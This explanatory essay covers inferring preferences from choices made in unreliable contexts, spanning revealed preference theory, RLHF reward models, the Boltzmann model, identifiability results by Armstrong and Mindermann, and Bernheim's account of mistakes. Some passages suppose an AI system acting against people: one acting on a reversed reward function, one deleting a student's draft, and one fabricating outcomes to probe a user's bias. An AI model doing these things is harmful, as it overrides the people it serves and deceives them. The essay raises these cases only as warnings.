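# Learning preferences from choices when some choice contexts are unreliable

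## How preferences are inferred from choices

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from what they choose. Economists infer preferences from shopping baskets, pension plans and insurance policies, usually to judge whether some change would leave people better off. AI developers infer them from people's comparisons of a model's outputs, then train the model to produce more of what people like. In both fields, people make some choices while confused, rushed or unaware of what they are choosing, and a method that treats every choice as evidence of what they want will include those errors in its estimate of their preferences.

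Sometimes there is other evidence about how a person made a choice. The person may have failed a test of whether they understood the options, or answered faster than anyone could read them. Economists call this nonchoice evidence, and the problem is what to do with a choice once such evidence has cast doubt on it. An analyst might delete the choice, give it less weight, or model the error and correct for it. All of these presuppose some method for getting from choices to preferences in the first place, and there are two main ones. Call the person or AI system whose preferences are at issue the chooser, and call the ranking that the analyst hopes to recover the true preference. (Whether there always is such a ranking is a matter of dispute.)

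### Revealed preference

The older method comes from economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once explained decisions by the pursuit of pleasure, then grew uneasy about relying on a quantity they could not measure accurately. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far. The more common view today is that a preference is a state of mind for which choice is evidence. This allows a choice to be mistaken, which would be impossible if a preference were simply a pattern of choice.

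Economists kept the technique. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) state the principle in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*: a consumer who takes one basket of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. Suppose a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2, and a shopper spends 10 on four loaves and three cheeses. Six loaves and one cheese would have cost 8. Since the shopper could have afforded this second basket, choosing the first counts as preferring it.

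If the price of cheese rises to 3 and the shopper buys the second basket for 9, the two purchases are consistent, since the first basket would now cost 13. But if loaves rise to 2 and cheeses fall to 1, and the shopper pays 13 for the second basket when the first would have cost 11, the two purchases imply opposite preferences. Samuelson's consistency condition, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules this out. It states that a chooser who takes x when y is available does not take y on another occasion when x is available.

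Suppose a chooser picks exactly one option from every nonempty subset of a finite list of options. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give the standard result that the choices meet the consistency condition if and only if there is a single ranking such that the chooser always takes the top-ranked option on offer.

The main step of the proof shows that pairwise choices form a ranking, in which x is above y if the chooser takes x from the pair. This would fail if the choices formed a cycle, with x beating y, y beating z, and z beating x. But if the chooser were then offered all three, whichever one they took would be beaten by another in a pair. If they took x, for instance, they would have chosen x when z was available and z when x was available, which the condition forbids. The pairwise choices therefore can't form a cycle, so they give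 a ranking.

Real data never include a shopper's choices from every possible set, and with gaps in the record, preferences can form a cycle even when no two choices directly contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* gives a stronger condition that rules out cycles of any length. For example, if x is chosen over y in one case and y over z in another, then z must not be chosen over x. Sydney Afriat extended the idea to finite records of prices and purchases in 1967. By his theorem, as stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), a continuous and increasing utility function can account for such a record if and only if the record contains no cycle of revealed preferences that includes a strict preference.

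So an economist can always construct a utility function that fits a consistent record of choices. The function only ranks baskets, and its numbers don't measure how much more the chooser likes one basket than another. Violating the condition also isn't necessarily a mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays at a friend's house when offered tea, but goes home on the next visit when offered tea or cocaine. The visitor chose tea over going home the first time and going home over tea the second. This reversal is sensible because the visitor learned something about the friend from the options.

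### Reward learning from human feedback

The second method is much newer, and most of its users want to build something with the preferences they infer. A language model trained only to predict text or imitate good answers may still give unhelpful, misleading or unsafe ones. Developers use a family of techniques called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to correct this. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

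Developers first fine-tune the model on answers written by people. They then collect comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt and two responses and says which is better. This is far easier than writing an ideal response. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments, in which models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking for recent changes, and the rater preferred this second answer.

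From many such comparisons the developers fit a reward model. This is commonly a copy of the language model with its last layer removed and a new one put in its place, which outputs a single number for each pair of prompt and response. That number is the reward, r, and the function that assigns it stands in for the raters' preferences. In the last stage the developers train the policy, meaning the language model considered as a rule that gives every possible response a probability, so that it earns a high reward without moving too far from where it started. A penalty with strength τ holds it back. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives response y, the ideal result of this stage has probabilities proportional to

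π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ).

A small τ therefore magnifies differences in reward. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. But Liu and colleagues show that the best-known of these methods relies on the same assumption about how raters choose.

Raters can also compare things other than text. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), raters watched pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers left the comparison out of the database.

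### The Boltzmann model

Anyone who applies Samuelson's condition to ratings will see it fail almost at once. Show the same two responses to a hundred raters and some will pick each. Show them to one rater on two different days and the answer may change. Reward learning needs a rule that lets choices vary and still ties them to reward, and the usual one is the Boltzmann model. For a chooser facing a set of options X, the probability of choosing x is

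P(x from X) = exp(β r(x)) / Σ exp(β r(z)),

where the sum runs over every option z in X. Better options have a higher chance, and the number β, the rationality parameter, governs how closely choices follow reward. At β = 0 the chooser picks at random. As β grows, the chance of picking the best option approaches certainty.

With only two options, dividing the top and the bottom of the fraction by exp(β r(x)) gives

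P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r(x) − r(y)))).

If β(r(x) − r(y)) is 0, the chooser takes each option half the time. At 1 the chooser takes x about 73% of the time, at 2 about 88%, and at 3 about 95%. Errors in this model are therefore common when r(x) and r(y) are close and rare when they are far apart. As long as β is positive, the chooser takes the better option more than half the time.

The formula has several names. With β set to 1, the two-option form is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this model a useful approximation that often works well. Elo ratings in chess use a close relative of it to estimate the chance that one player beats another from the gap in their ratings. Economists call the general form multinomial logit, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax.

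Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and AI researchers who study sequences of decisions arrived at this same formula independently. The two fields interpret it differently. In the economists' version, the chooser always takes the best option, but which option is best depends partly on a passing circumstance that the observer cannot see, so the choice only looks random from outside. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the formula can also describe a noisy or unreliable rater, in which case the randomness comes from the rater. Both interpretations give identical probabilities, so I see no way to choose between them from the fit alone.

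The probability of choosing x over y depends on β and the rewards only through the product β(r(x) − r(y)). If raters choose x 73% of the time, this product is about 1. β could be 1 and the difference in reward 1. β could also be 0.1 and the difference 10, which would mean that the raters care a great deal but choose carelessly. Or β could be 10 and the difference 0.1, which would mean that they choose very carefully between options they value almost equally. Because all three cases predict 73%, even unlimited comparisons could not tell them apart. In statistical terms, β and the scale of r are not separately identifiable. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only differences in reward are meaningful.

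The usual solution is to set β to 1 and measure reward in the resulting units. This is harmless as long as all the choices come from the same conditions. If the same rewards governed choices under two sets of conditions, the data could determine the ratio of the two β's, but neither β by itself.

### Choice sets and choice contexts

The formulas so far include only the options and the one chosen, not the conditions of the choice. Rubinstein and Salant show how this omission can mislead. A decision maker who likes whatever is on top receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, piled alphabetically, and chooses A without reading either file. An observer wrongly concludes that the decision maker prefers A. Rubinstein and Salant argue that an analyst who can observe the order of the options has no good reason to ignore it.

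Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, supply the notation. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the choice set, the options among which the chooser selects: a red car and a green car, say, or the funds in a pension plan, or two responses to a prompt. The second element, d, is the choice context, which covers conditions of the choice that are not part of the options. The order of a list is one such condition. Others are a default that takes effect if the chooser does nothing, and an arbitrary number that someone mentions beforehand. (X is the set on offer, which may differ from the set the chooser has in mind.)

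Deciding what belongs to an option and what belongs to the context is partly a matter of judgment. If an analyst wrote every circumstance into the description of the options, a red car chosen on a Tuesday would be a different option from the same car chosen on a Wednesday. No option would ever appear twice, so the analyst could learn nothing about one choice from another. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would happen if someone else made the decision on the chooser's behalf. The car would still be red, so colour belongs to the option. The time at which the chooser decides belongs to the context, because the chooser would no longer be deciding.

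Ordinary revealed preference theory is the special case in which the context d makes no difference. When it does, a chooser can take x from a set in one context and y from the same set in another. These choices violate the consistency condition, and an observer cannot tell from them alone which context is unreliable.

### Two hundred comparisons

In a small invented dataset, raters compare two answers to a factual question. S is short and correct, while L is long and contains an error. The choice set is always {S, L}, but the raters work in two contexts, one with a reference answer at hand and one with a tight time limit.

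| Choice context | Comparisons | Chose S | Chose L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer at hand | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Tight time limit | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Pooled | 200 | 90 | 110 |

(Bernheim and Rangel let the choice set depend on the information available to the chooser, so on a strict reading the reference answer changes the set. It is simpler to count it as context, because S and L are the same two texts either way.)

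A developer who ignores context will pool the two hundred comparisons. S wins 90 of them, or 45%. With β = 1, the best-fitting reward difference is the one at which the Boltzmann model predicts exactly that share:

r(S) − r(L) = ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.20.

The reward model scores L, the answer with the error, 0.20 higher than the other answer, and training can turn this small difference in score into a large difference in how often the policy gives each answer. Suppose the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer and τ is 0.1. The formula for the ideal policy multiplies the odds in favour of L by exp(0.20/0.1), which is a little over 7. When the trained policy gives one of these two answers, it therefore gives L about 88% of the time.

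Collecting more data of the same kind would not help. With two hundred comparisons, the usual standard error of the estimate is about 0.14, so even its sign is uncertain. With twenty thousand comparisons and the same shares in each context, the estimate would still be −0.20, but the standard error would be about 0.014. If the raters want correct answers, the developer would then be confident in a wrong estimate.

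The estimate depends on the mix of contexts, even when the raters' preferences stay the same. If the developer had collected 150 comparisons with the reference answer and 50 under the time limit, and S had won the same share in each context as before, S would have won 115 of the 200 and the estimate would have been about +0.30.

The pooled figure therefore describes neither group of comparisons, and its sign depends on how many of each the developer gathered. The first hundred seem to be better evidence because those raters had the means to catch the error. The developer still has to decide what to do with the second hundred.

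## Why choices alone cannot show which choices are mistakes

The developer with two hundred comparisons of S and L might start by guessing which context distorted the raters' judgment. If it was the time limit, only the choices made with the reference answer show what raters want, and with β = 1 the reward difference r(S) − r(L) is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If it was the reference answer, perhaps because raters felt obliged to agree with it, the hurried choices are the better evidence, and the difference is ln(20/80), or about −1.39.

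Both accounts predict exactly the observed 70% and 20%, so more comparisons under the same conditions would not show which is right. If raters prefer S by 0.85 on the reward scale, the time limit must have shifted their choices toward L by 2.23. If they prefer L by 1.39, the reference answer must have shifted their choices toward S by 2.23. Other accounts also fit. For example, raters might prefer S by 5, with the reference answer shifting their choices toward L by 4.15 and the time limit shifting them toward L by 6.39.

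Carelessness alone can't explain the pattern, because a chooser who follows the Boltzmann model with a positive β favours the better option in every context. So if the raters' preferences stayed the same, something led them to favour the worse answer in at least one context.

To find out which context produced the mistake, one could ask the raters which of the two conditions they would rather choose in. Bernheim considers this proposal in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) and finds its logic unclear. Choosing between the conditions is another choice between the same options, made in a third context. If it agrees with one of the first two choices, that doesn't show that the other was a mistake.

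### Any reward function fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the difficulty is general. It describes a chooser with two components. The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, includes all of the chooser's skill, ignorance and bias, and turns R into a policy, π = p(R), which is a complete list of what the chooser does in each situation. An observer sees π and wants to know R.

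Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the chooser's policy π perfectly, including what the chooser would do in situations that never arise, so further observation would add nothing. They call a planner p and a reward function R compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. So whether the raters want correct answers, long answers or answers full of spelling mistakes, some planner would turn that preference into the choices they made.

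This ambiguity is worse than the one about the scale of reward, which doesn't affect how options are ranked. It is also worse than the ambiguity that arises when a chooser always acts optimally but one environment reveals too little, because the observer can resolve that by watching the chooser in other environments. To judge how well a reward function explains the behaviour, the observer needs to know how probable the various planners are, and can't learn this from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to Hume's claim that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

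They also ask how badly an AI system could do if it acted in this state of ignorance. The regret of a policy is the reward it gives up compared with the best policy for the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a system that sees a corrupted version of its reward. If the true reward function could be anything, then for any policy q that the system follows,

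max over R of Reg(q, R) ≥ ½ × max over q′ and R of Reg(q′, R).

In words, some reward function makes the system's regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

Suppose a system can only answer S or L, and each answer is worth between −1 and 1. The worst possible regret is 2, when the system gives an answer worth −1 and the other was worth 1. Tossing a coin lowers the worst-case expected regret to 1, half the maximum. Any rule that favours one answer does worse than the coin if that answer is the bad one.

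The bound concerns the worst case and doesn't predict how a system trained on human choices will perform. Its developers may have good reasons to think the worst reward functions are unlikely, but those reasons have to come from something other than the choices.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accept the ambiguity and plan around it. They keep every reward function that fits the feedback and choose whatever has the smallest worst-case loss. If the only candidates for r(S) − r(L) are 0.85 and −1.39, this rule gives S 38% of the time and L 62% of the time, for an expected loss of about 0.53 under either candidate. Always giving L could lose 0.85, and always giving S could lose 1.39.

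This is a sensible hedge, but the resulting system gives the incorrect answer more often than the correct one. The method also assumes a correct model of how feedback depends on reward, which it uses to determine which reward functions fit. Without such a model, every reward function stays in the set, and the worst case is no better than the bound above allows.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

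Results of this kind are common in learning theory, and the usual response is to prefer simple hypotheses. For example, infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a line, but people normally choose the line. Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that we can't expect the true planner and reward function to be the simplest pair that produces the behaviour.

They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then construct three pairs that are compatible with any policy whatsoever. Take a single rater who chooses S with the reference answer at hand and L under the time limit:

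- The indifferent planner produces the rater's policy whatever the reward, and the reward function is zero everywhere. The rater wants nothing and is following a script.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the rater does and 0 to everything else. The rater wants S when there is a reference answer and L when there is a time limit, and never makes a mistake.
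- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever the rater does and 0 to everything else. The rater always wants the opposite of what they do.

These three pairs are absurd accounts of a person, but they are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be. A program that outputs the simplest compatible pair needs only a short addition to output the policy, since it can run the planner on the reward function. Another short addition turns the policy into any of the three absurd pairs. So none of the three needs a much longer program than the simplest pair does.

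Every pair of a planner p and a reward function R also has an opposite pair that produces the same behaviour. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of the reward function it is given and then acts as p would. Applying −p to −R gives the same policy as applying p to R, and the two pairs are about equally complex. Behaviour and simplicity therefore give an observer little basis for telling whether a chooser pursues R fairly well or wants the opposite of R and pursues it very badly.

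These results depend on the computer language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the correct pair is the single character 0 and all other pairs need enormously long programs. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language c-reasonable if the conversions just described add at most c to the length of a program. They prove that in such a language, the programs for the three absurd pairs are at most c longer than the program for the simplest compatible pair, and that reversed twins differ in length by at most c. They argue, but do not prove, that c should be small in any sensible language. For example, the greedy planner takes little more than a loop that compares rewards and keeps the highest. Defining a reasonable language in general is an old and open problem.

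Even with a small c, these propositions don't rule out that the correct pair is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is considerably longer than the simplest, though they describe their case as mostly qualitative. One argument is that a correct pair must contain a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A correct pair would have to specify the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine, and for one person as well as on average. In the absurd pairs, by contrast, the chooser either makes no errors or makes the same error at every step.

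They also point out that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and even with the order of the questions, so an account of someone's biases partly reflects who wrote it. Finally, people have long looked for a simple way to separate wants from errors, and no one has found one.

I find this the weakest part of the argument. Someone swayed by irrelevant digits has a complicated policy, because it includes every effect of those digits. The shortest program for that policy might well represent what the person wants and then distort it. In that case the correct pair would be the simplest, and the absurd pairs would be slightly longer.

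The variation in people's judgments is better evidence because it suggests that the correct pair contains information that the policy lacks. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) makes the related point that there is more uncertainty, measured as entropy, about the pair than about the policy. But uncertainty about which pair is correct doesn't imply that the correct pair is long.

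Small differences in length might also matter. A standard way to favor simplicity is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its program, so a ten-bit difference gives odds of about a thousand to one in favor of the shorter program. This could rule out some of the absurd pairs, but it is much less likely to rule out a reversed twin, because searching for the lowest number takes about as much code as searching for the highest, and a table of rewards is about the same length with the signs flipped.

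Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If running time counts as well as length, the greedy pair looks worse, because it has to run the policy once for every available action. But the indifferent planner is about as fast as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that this measure doesn't rule out the other two pairs either, provided the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as a chooser who is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

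Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already predict everything the chooser would do. The observer needs the reward function to find out what the chooser wants and satisfy it. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* calls this the preference stance. A reversed twin makes perfect predictions, but an AI system that acted on it would work against the chooser. The argument against relying on simplicity therefore need not carry over to physics, where researchers also explain what they see by two things, laws and initial conditions, and simplicity seems to serve them well.

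Preferring the simpler account does not help the developer with the S and L data choose between the two main accounts, because each needs one reward difference and one distortion.

### One model, two readings

The planners in these proofs are so strange that a practical person might ignore them. Bernheim reaches a similar conclusion with a model that an economist might really use. Suppose that everyone agrees on how people choose from a set X:

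choose the x with the highest s(x), among those for which u(x) > t(X).

Here s and u are two scores and t(X) is a threshold. Norman, an invented economist, takes s to measure salience (how eye-catching an option is) and u to measure utility, so he thinks people choose the most salient option that is good enough. Norma, also an economist, swaps the two labels, so she thinks people choose the best option among those they notice. Their daughter Felicity believes that s and u are both preferences, which people struggle to reconcile.

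Suppose that L has s = 9 and u = 5, that S has s = 4 and u = 8, and that the threshold is 3. Both options pass, so Norman, Norma and Felicity all predict that the chooser will take L. Norman concludes that the chooser would have been better off with S, while Norma concludes that L was the right choice. Felicity can't say until she decides how to weigh one preference against the other. Observing more choices would not settle their disagreement, because all three make the same prediction about every choice.

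They might ask people how satisfied they are. If satisfaction were correlated with u but not with s, Norman would have a strong case. Bernheim thinks satisfaction would more likely be correlated with both, because attractive options also tend to draw attention.

In a common economic model of impatience, people give extra weight to the present. Many economists call this a bias and judge people's welfare by the patient part of the model. But as Bernheim points out, someone could equally hold that happiness comes from living in the moment and that people overthink their plans for the future. The same model, with the same parameter values, would then support the opposite advice.

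Bernheim proposes a principle that excludes some of the stranger accounts. Suppose Norman never orders salad, and an economist claims that he prefers it but always orders something else out of habit. If there is no setting in which Norman would break the habit, Bernheim says we should ask whether the economist has merely invented the preference. This counts against the anti-greedy planner, which in every setting acts against what the chooser wants, and arguably against the indifferent planner, which always ignores it.

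The principle doesn't count against the greedy planner account, because on that account no choice is distorted. It also doesn't help decide between the two main accounts of S and L, because each includes a context that is free of distortion. And no one could learn the principle itself by watching people choose.

### Stating the assumption openly

Armstrong and Mindermann call a principle of this kind a normative assumption. It is a belief about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that does not come from observation. They think such assumptions are unavoidable. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. So people must share some normative assumptions, and the practical task is to find a small set that is good enough.

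One assumption would be enough for S and L. If the developer assumes that people comparing answers to a factual question want the correct one, then S must have the higher reward and the hurried choices were distorted. Writing this assumption down also lets others dispute it. They might point out, for example, that the instructions asked raters for the most readable answer.

A wrong assumption about how people choose may fit their choices just as well as a right one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long things take will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. If the observer instead attributes the same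 behaviour to impatience, they may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues remark that nobody would want an AI system to act on that second conclusion by deleting the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

It may also help to look at how the chooser reached a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and must call or fold against Bob. She may want to win money or to flatter Bob by losing to him, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. If she calls because her cards make a win likely, she wants the money, but if she calls because Bob's confident play has convinced her that he will win, she wants to lose.

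Someone who could read her decision procedure could tell the two apart, even though the action is the same, but only if they knew that the part labelled as her estimate of winning really is that estimate. This is hard to establish even for a computer program, and harder for a brain, which has no labels. Such evidence goes beyond the choice itself, and interpreting it takes further assumptions.

### Learning a chooser's biases where the reward is known

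If the observer knew the planner, much of the problem would disappear. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* points out that someone who knows both the planner and the policy can deduce the reward function. This works only if the planner responds to reward, since the indifferent planner gives the same policy for every reward function. One might therefore study how a person goes wrong on tasks where their aims are known, then use those findings to interpret their choices on other tasks.

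In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn preferences from the choices of simulated choosers that moved around a grid collecting rewards. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to nearby temptations. The researchers first assumed that a chooser plans in the same way in similar environments. This was not enough, because a chooser who maximises a reward function R makes the same choices as one who minimises −R. They also had to assume either that the chooser is close to optimal or that the observer knows the reward function for some of the tasks.

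One study trained a neural network to imitate the chooser's planning on tasks with known rewards. It then held the network fixed and searched for the reward function that would make the network reproduce the chooser's behaviour on a new task. Learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned much less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting errors were far larger than the benefit.

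That obstacle now looks like a limitation of the method. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, skip the planner and train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour. On the grid tasks that Shah and colleagues designed, the network came close to the best possible score for every type of chooser.

They also tested it on a simulated robot arm. In one test, the arm only gestured toward the place where an object should go and never picked it up. A policy trained on the inferred reward function scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means ending no closer than at the start. Training on the true reward function gave 0.90, and methods that imitate the behaviour scored zero or less.

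The method needs a lot of labelled data. In a harder version of the pick-and-place task, where the arm circled the wrong spot, the score was 0.78 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. When the labels missed regions that the new policy later explored, the inferred reward function sometimes gave high rewards for the wrong behaviour.

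Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of data grows, the inferred reward approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough, that training finds the best fit, and that the behaviour comes from the same distribution in training and in use.

An average of this kind can still be misleading. Suppose that in the training tasks, whenever raters chose S 70% of the time with a reference answer and 20% of the time under a time limit, half of the groups preferred S by 0.85 and half preferred L by 1.39. The method would then report a reward difference of −0.27, which is the correct average but does not match the preference of any group.

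The training labels now contain the normative assumption. In these experiments a simulator supplied the rewards, but with people, someone has to decide what they wanted. A developer could pay raters for each correct answer to a set of arithmetic questions, assume that they want the money, and measure how the time limit changes their choices. Applying the result to S and L would mean assuming that the time limit distorts choices in the same way when the question is different and there is no money to win. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

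### Intervening instead of observing

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Observation to Intervention* whether an AI system could expose a user's bias by changing what happens to the user. In their model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with an unknown probability of success. The user learns from experience and tends to pick whatever seems to succeed most often. A biased user misperceives some outcomes. The AI system sees the user's choices but not the outcomes.

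Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and a user correctly perceives 75% of successes but mistakes 25% of failures for successes. To this user, the options seem to succeed 65% and 45% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed at those rates would have the same experience. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the two users start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, any given sequence of choices is equally likely to come from either one. In simulations, classifiers used to identify the biased user from as many as 800 choices were right half the time.

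Biechy and colleagues then consider a form of confirmation bias in which the more confident a user is that an option is good, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes. The system can test for this by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user who was confident to begin with barely notices the failures and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures can distinguish the two users with an arbitrarily small chance of error. In one set of simulations, 16 failures were enough to tell them apart reliably.

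The test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on the user's beliefs. For example, a run of forced failures looks the same to a user who overlooks some successes but always recognises a failure as it does to an unbiased user, so it can't reveal the bias. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether other interventions would work against fixed biases like this one, and whether observation alone could detect confirmation bias.

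Their results come from simulated users. They acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would frustrate a real person or drive them away, and they say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They would confine such tests to low-stakes settings where people have agreed to take part.

None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows what the chooser would do under every possible intervention. An intervention can reveal more of the policy, but it can't show which planner and reward function produced it. Biechy and colleagues can identify a bias because they assume that the user wants successes, learns in a particular way, and has either no bias or a bias of a specified form.

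A developer could try a gentler intervention: show the hurried raters the reference answer and ask whether they want to change their choice between S and L. If most of them switched to S, they might have noticed the error or deferred to the reference. To treat the second choice as a correction of the first, the developer would need an account of what makes a choice a mistake.

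## What makes a choice a mistake

People usually call a choice a mistake when it goes against what the chooser really prefers. This definition is circular for anyone who learns about preferences from choices, because an analyst has to know the true preference to identify the mistakes, but has to exclude the mistakes to find the true preference. The developer with the S and L data would be arguing that the hurried choices of L are mistakes because raters prefer S, and that raters prefer S because most choose it once the hurried choices are excluded.

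Bernheim and Rangel avoid circularity by defining a mistake without mentioning preferences. According to the summary in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), they call a choice situation suspect if its conditions impair the chooser's ability to attend to information, process it, or carry out a decision. A mistake is a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in situations that are not suspect.

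Suppose a rater has ten seconds to compare S with L, too little time to read both, and picks L. The time limit makes the situation suspect whether or not the choice was a mistake. The choice was a mistake if the rater picks S when given time to read both, but not if the rater picks L again. The developer can determine this without first deciding which answer raters want.

The developer still needs one normative assumption, that people choose better when they can see what they are choosing. But this is much weaker than assuming that raters want correct answers, and someone who prefers L could accept it too.

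"Impairment" is vague, though. A developer who thinks no sensible person would choose L could treat choosing L as a symptom of impairment. A later definition by Bernheim leaves less room for this.

### Norma's two boxes

In an example from Bernheim, Norma must choose between two closed boxes. The red one contains apples and the yellow one contains pears. She looked inside both earlier, but misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. Since she likes bananas more than apples, she takes the yellow box.

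Bernheim says that Norma suffers from characterization failure, meaning that her understanding of the options or their consequences is inconsistent with the information available to her. Her choice is a mistake only if there is also another option that she would choose over the yellow box in settings where characterization failure doesn't occur. If she would take the red box after looking inside again, taking the yellow one was a mistake, and anyone choosing for her should ignore that choice and give her the apples.

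But Norma might like pears more than apples. Then she would still take the yellow box after looking, so she made the right choice for the wrong reason. Someone who "corrected" her by handing over the apples would leave her worse off. A misunderstanding therefore gives us reason to doubt a choice, but doesn't by itself justify reversing it.

The same goes for raters. Suppose that each of the two hundred comparisons came from a different rater, that the two groups of raters are alike, that none of the hurried raters noticed the error in L, and that the raters with the reference answer understood both options. Eighty of the hundred hurried raters chose L. With the reference answer, 30 of the hundred would have chosen L, so at most 30 of the 80 would still have chosen it. At least 10 would have, because at most 20 of those 30 could be raters who had chosen S. Between 50 and 70 of the hurried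 choices of L were therefore mistakes, and the other 10 to 30 were right despite the misunderstanding.

Bernheim points out that the analyst can ignore Norma's choice if the analyst knows that she had forgotten the pears and would have taken the red box if she had remembered. The analyst doesn't need to know how she got confused, and so doesn't need to learn about the bananas.

### The pedestrian in London

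Bernheim takes another example from his work with Rangel. American visitors to London often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know the traffic comes from the right, and some of them are hurt or killed. If Bernheim saw someone do this in front of a bus, he would pull them back and expect thanks rather than a complaint about his interference.

Almost everyone would call this a mistake, but it is hard to justify the label without assuming that the pedestrian wants to live. Bernheim bases it on what the pedestrian believed. He doesn't rely on the choice being "obviously stupid", because that is not an objective standard and other people's choices often look stupid to someone who wants different things. Someone who knows that traffic comes from the right, looks left, and says "I thought it was safe to cross" has acted on a false belief about the road. Research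 on habits supports this explanation, since people do many familiar things half-automatically. The second condition holds if the same person waits at the kerb whenever they look both ways.

A pedestrian who looked right, saw the bus and stepped out anyway would not have made a mistake in this sense, because they did not misunderstand the traffic. There may be other good reasons to pull them back.

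Some of what people say after choosing can help identify mistakes. Norma might open the yellow box, see the pears and say she wishes she had picked the red one because apples would have made her happier. Or she might say she forgot there were pears in the box and would have picked the red one if she had remembered. Only the second remark shows characterization failure. She could make the first even if she had known about the pears all along and now weighs things differently, and there is no general reason to trust her later judgment over her earlier one. For the same reason, a rater's remark "I wish I had chosen S" is weaker evidence than "I didn't see that L had the wrong date".

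Bernheim's definition also distinguishes error from ignorance. Someone who carries an umbrella because the forecast gave an 80% chance of rain has made no mistake if it stays dry. Likewise, a rater who had no way of knowing the right date does not suffer from characterization failure, whereas a rater who knows it but skims past the wrong date in L does. A developer may want to discard both choices, but in the first case the developer would be replacing the rater's choice with the one the rater would have made with more information, not correcting a mistake.

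### Three ways for a decision to go wrong

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, put these ideas into symbols. A chooser picks an action x from a set X and cares about the consequences, y. Given the information I, each action leads to the various consequences with probabilities F(y | x, I). The function u gives a score to each such set of probabilities and stands for what the chooser cares about. The best choice solves

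max over x in X of u(F(· | x, I)).

In a characterization failure, the chooser uses the wrong set of options (Z instead of X) or the wrong probabilities (G instead of F). Norma has the right set of options, the two boxes, but the wrong probabilities, because she is sure that the yellow box will give her bananas. A rater who doesn't notice a button for "both answers are bad" has the wrong set. In a judgment failure, the chooser pursues the wrong objective (v instead of u). In an optimization failure, the chooser has the right options, probabilities and objective but doesn't find or take the best action.

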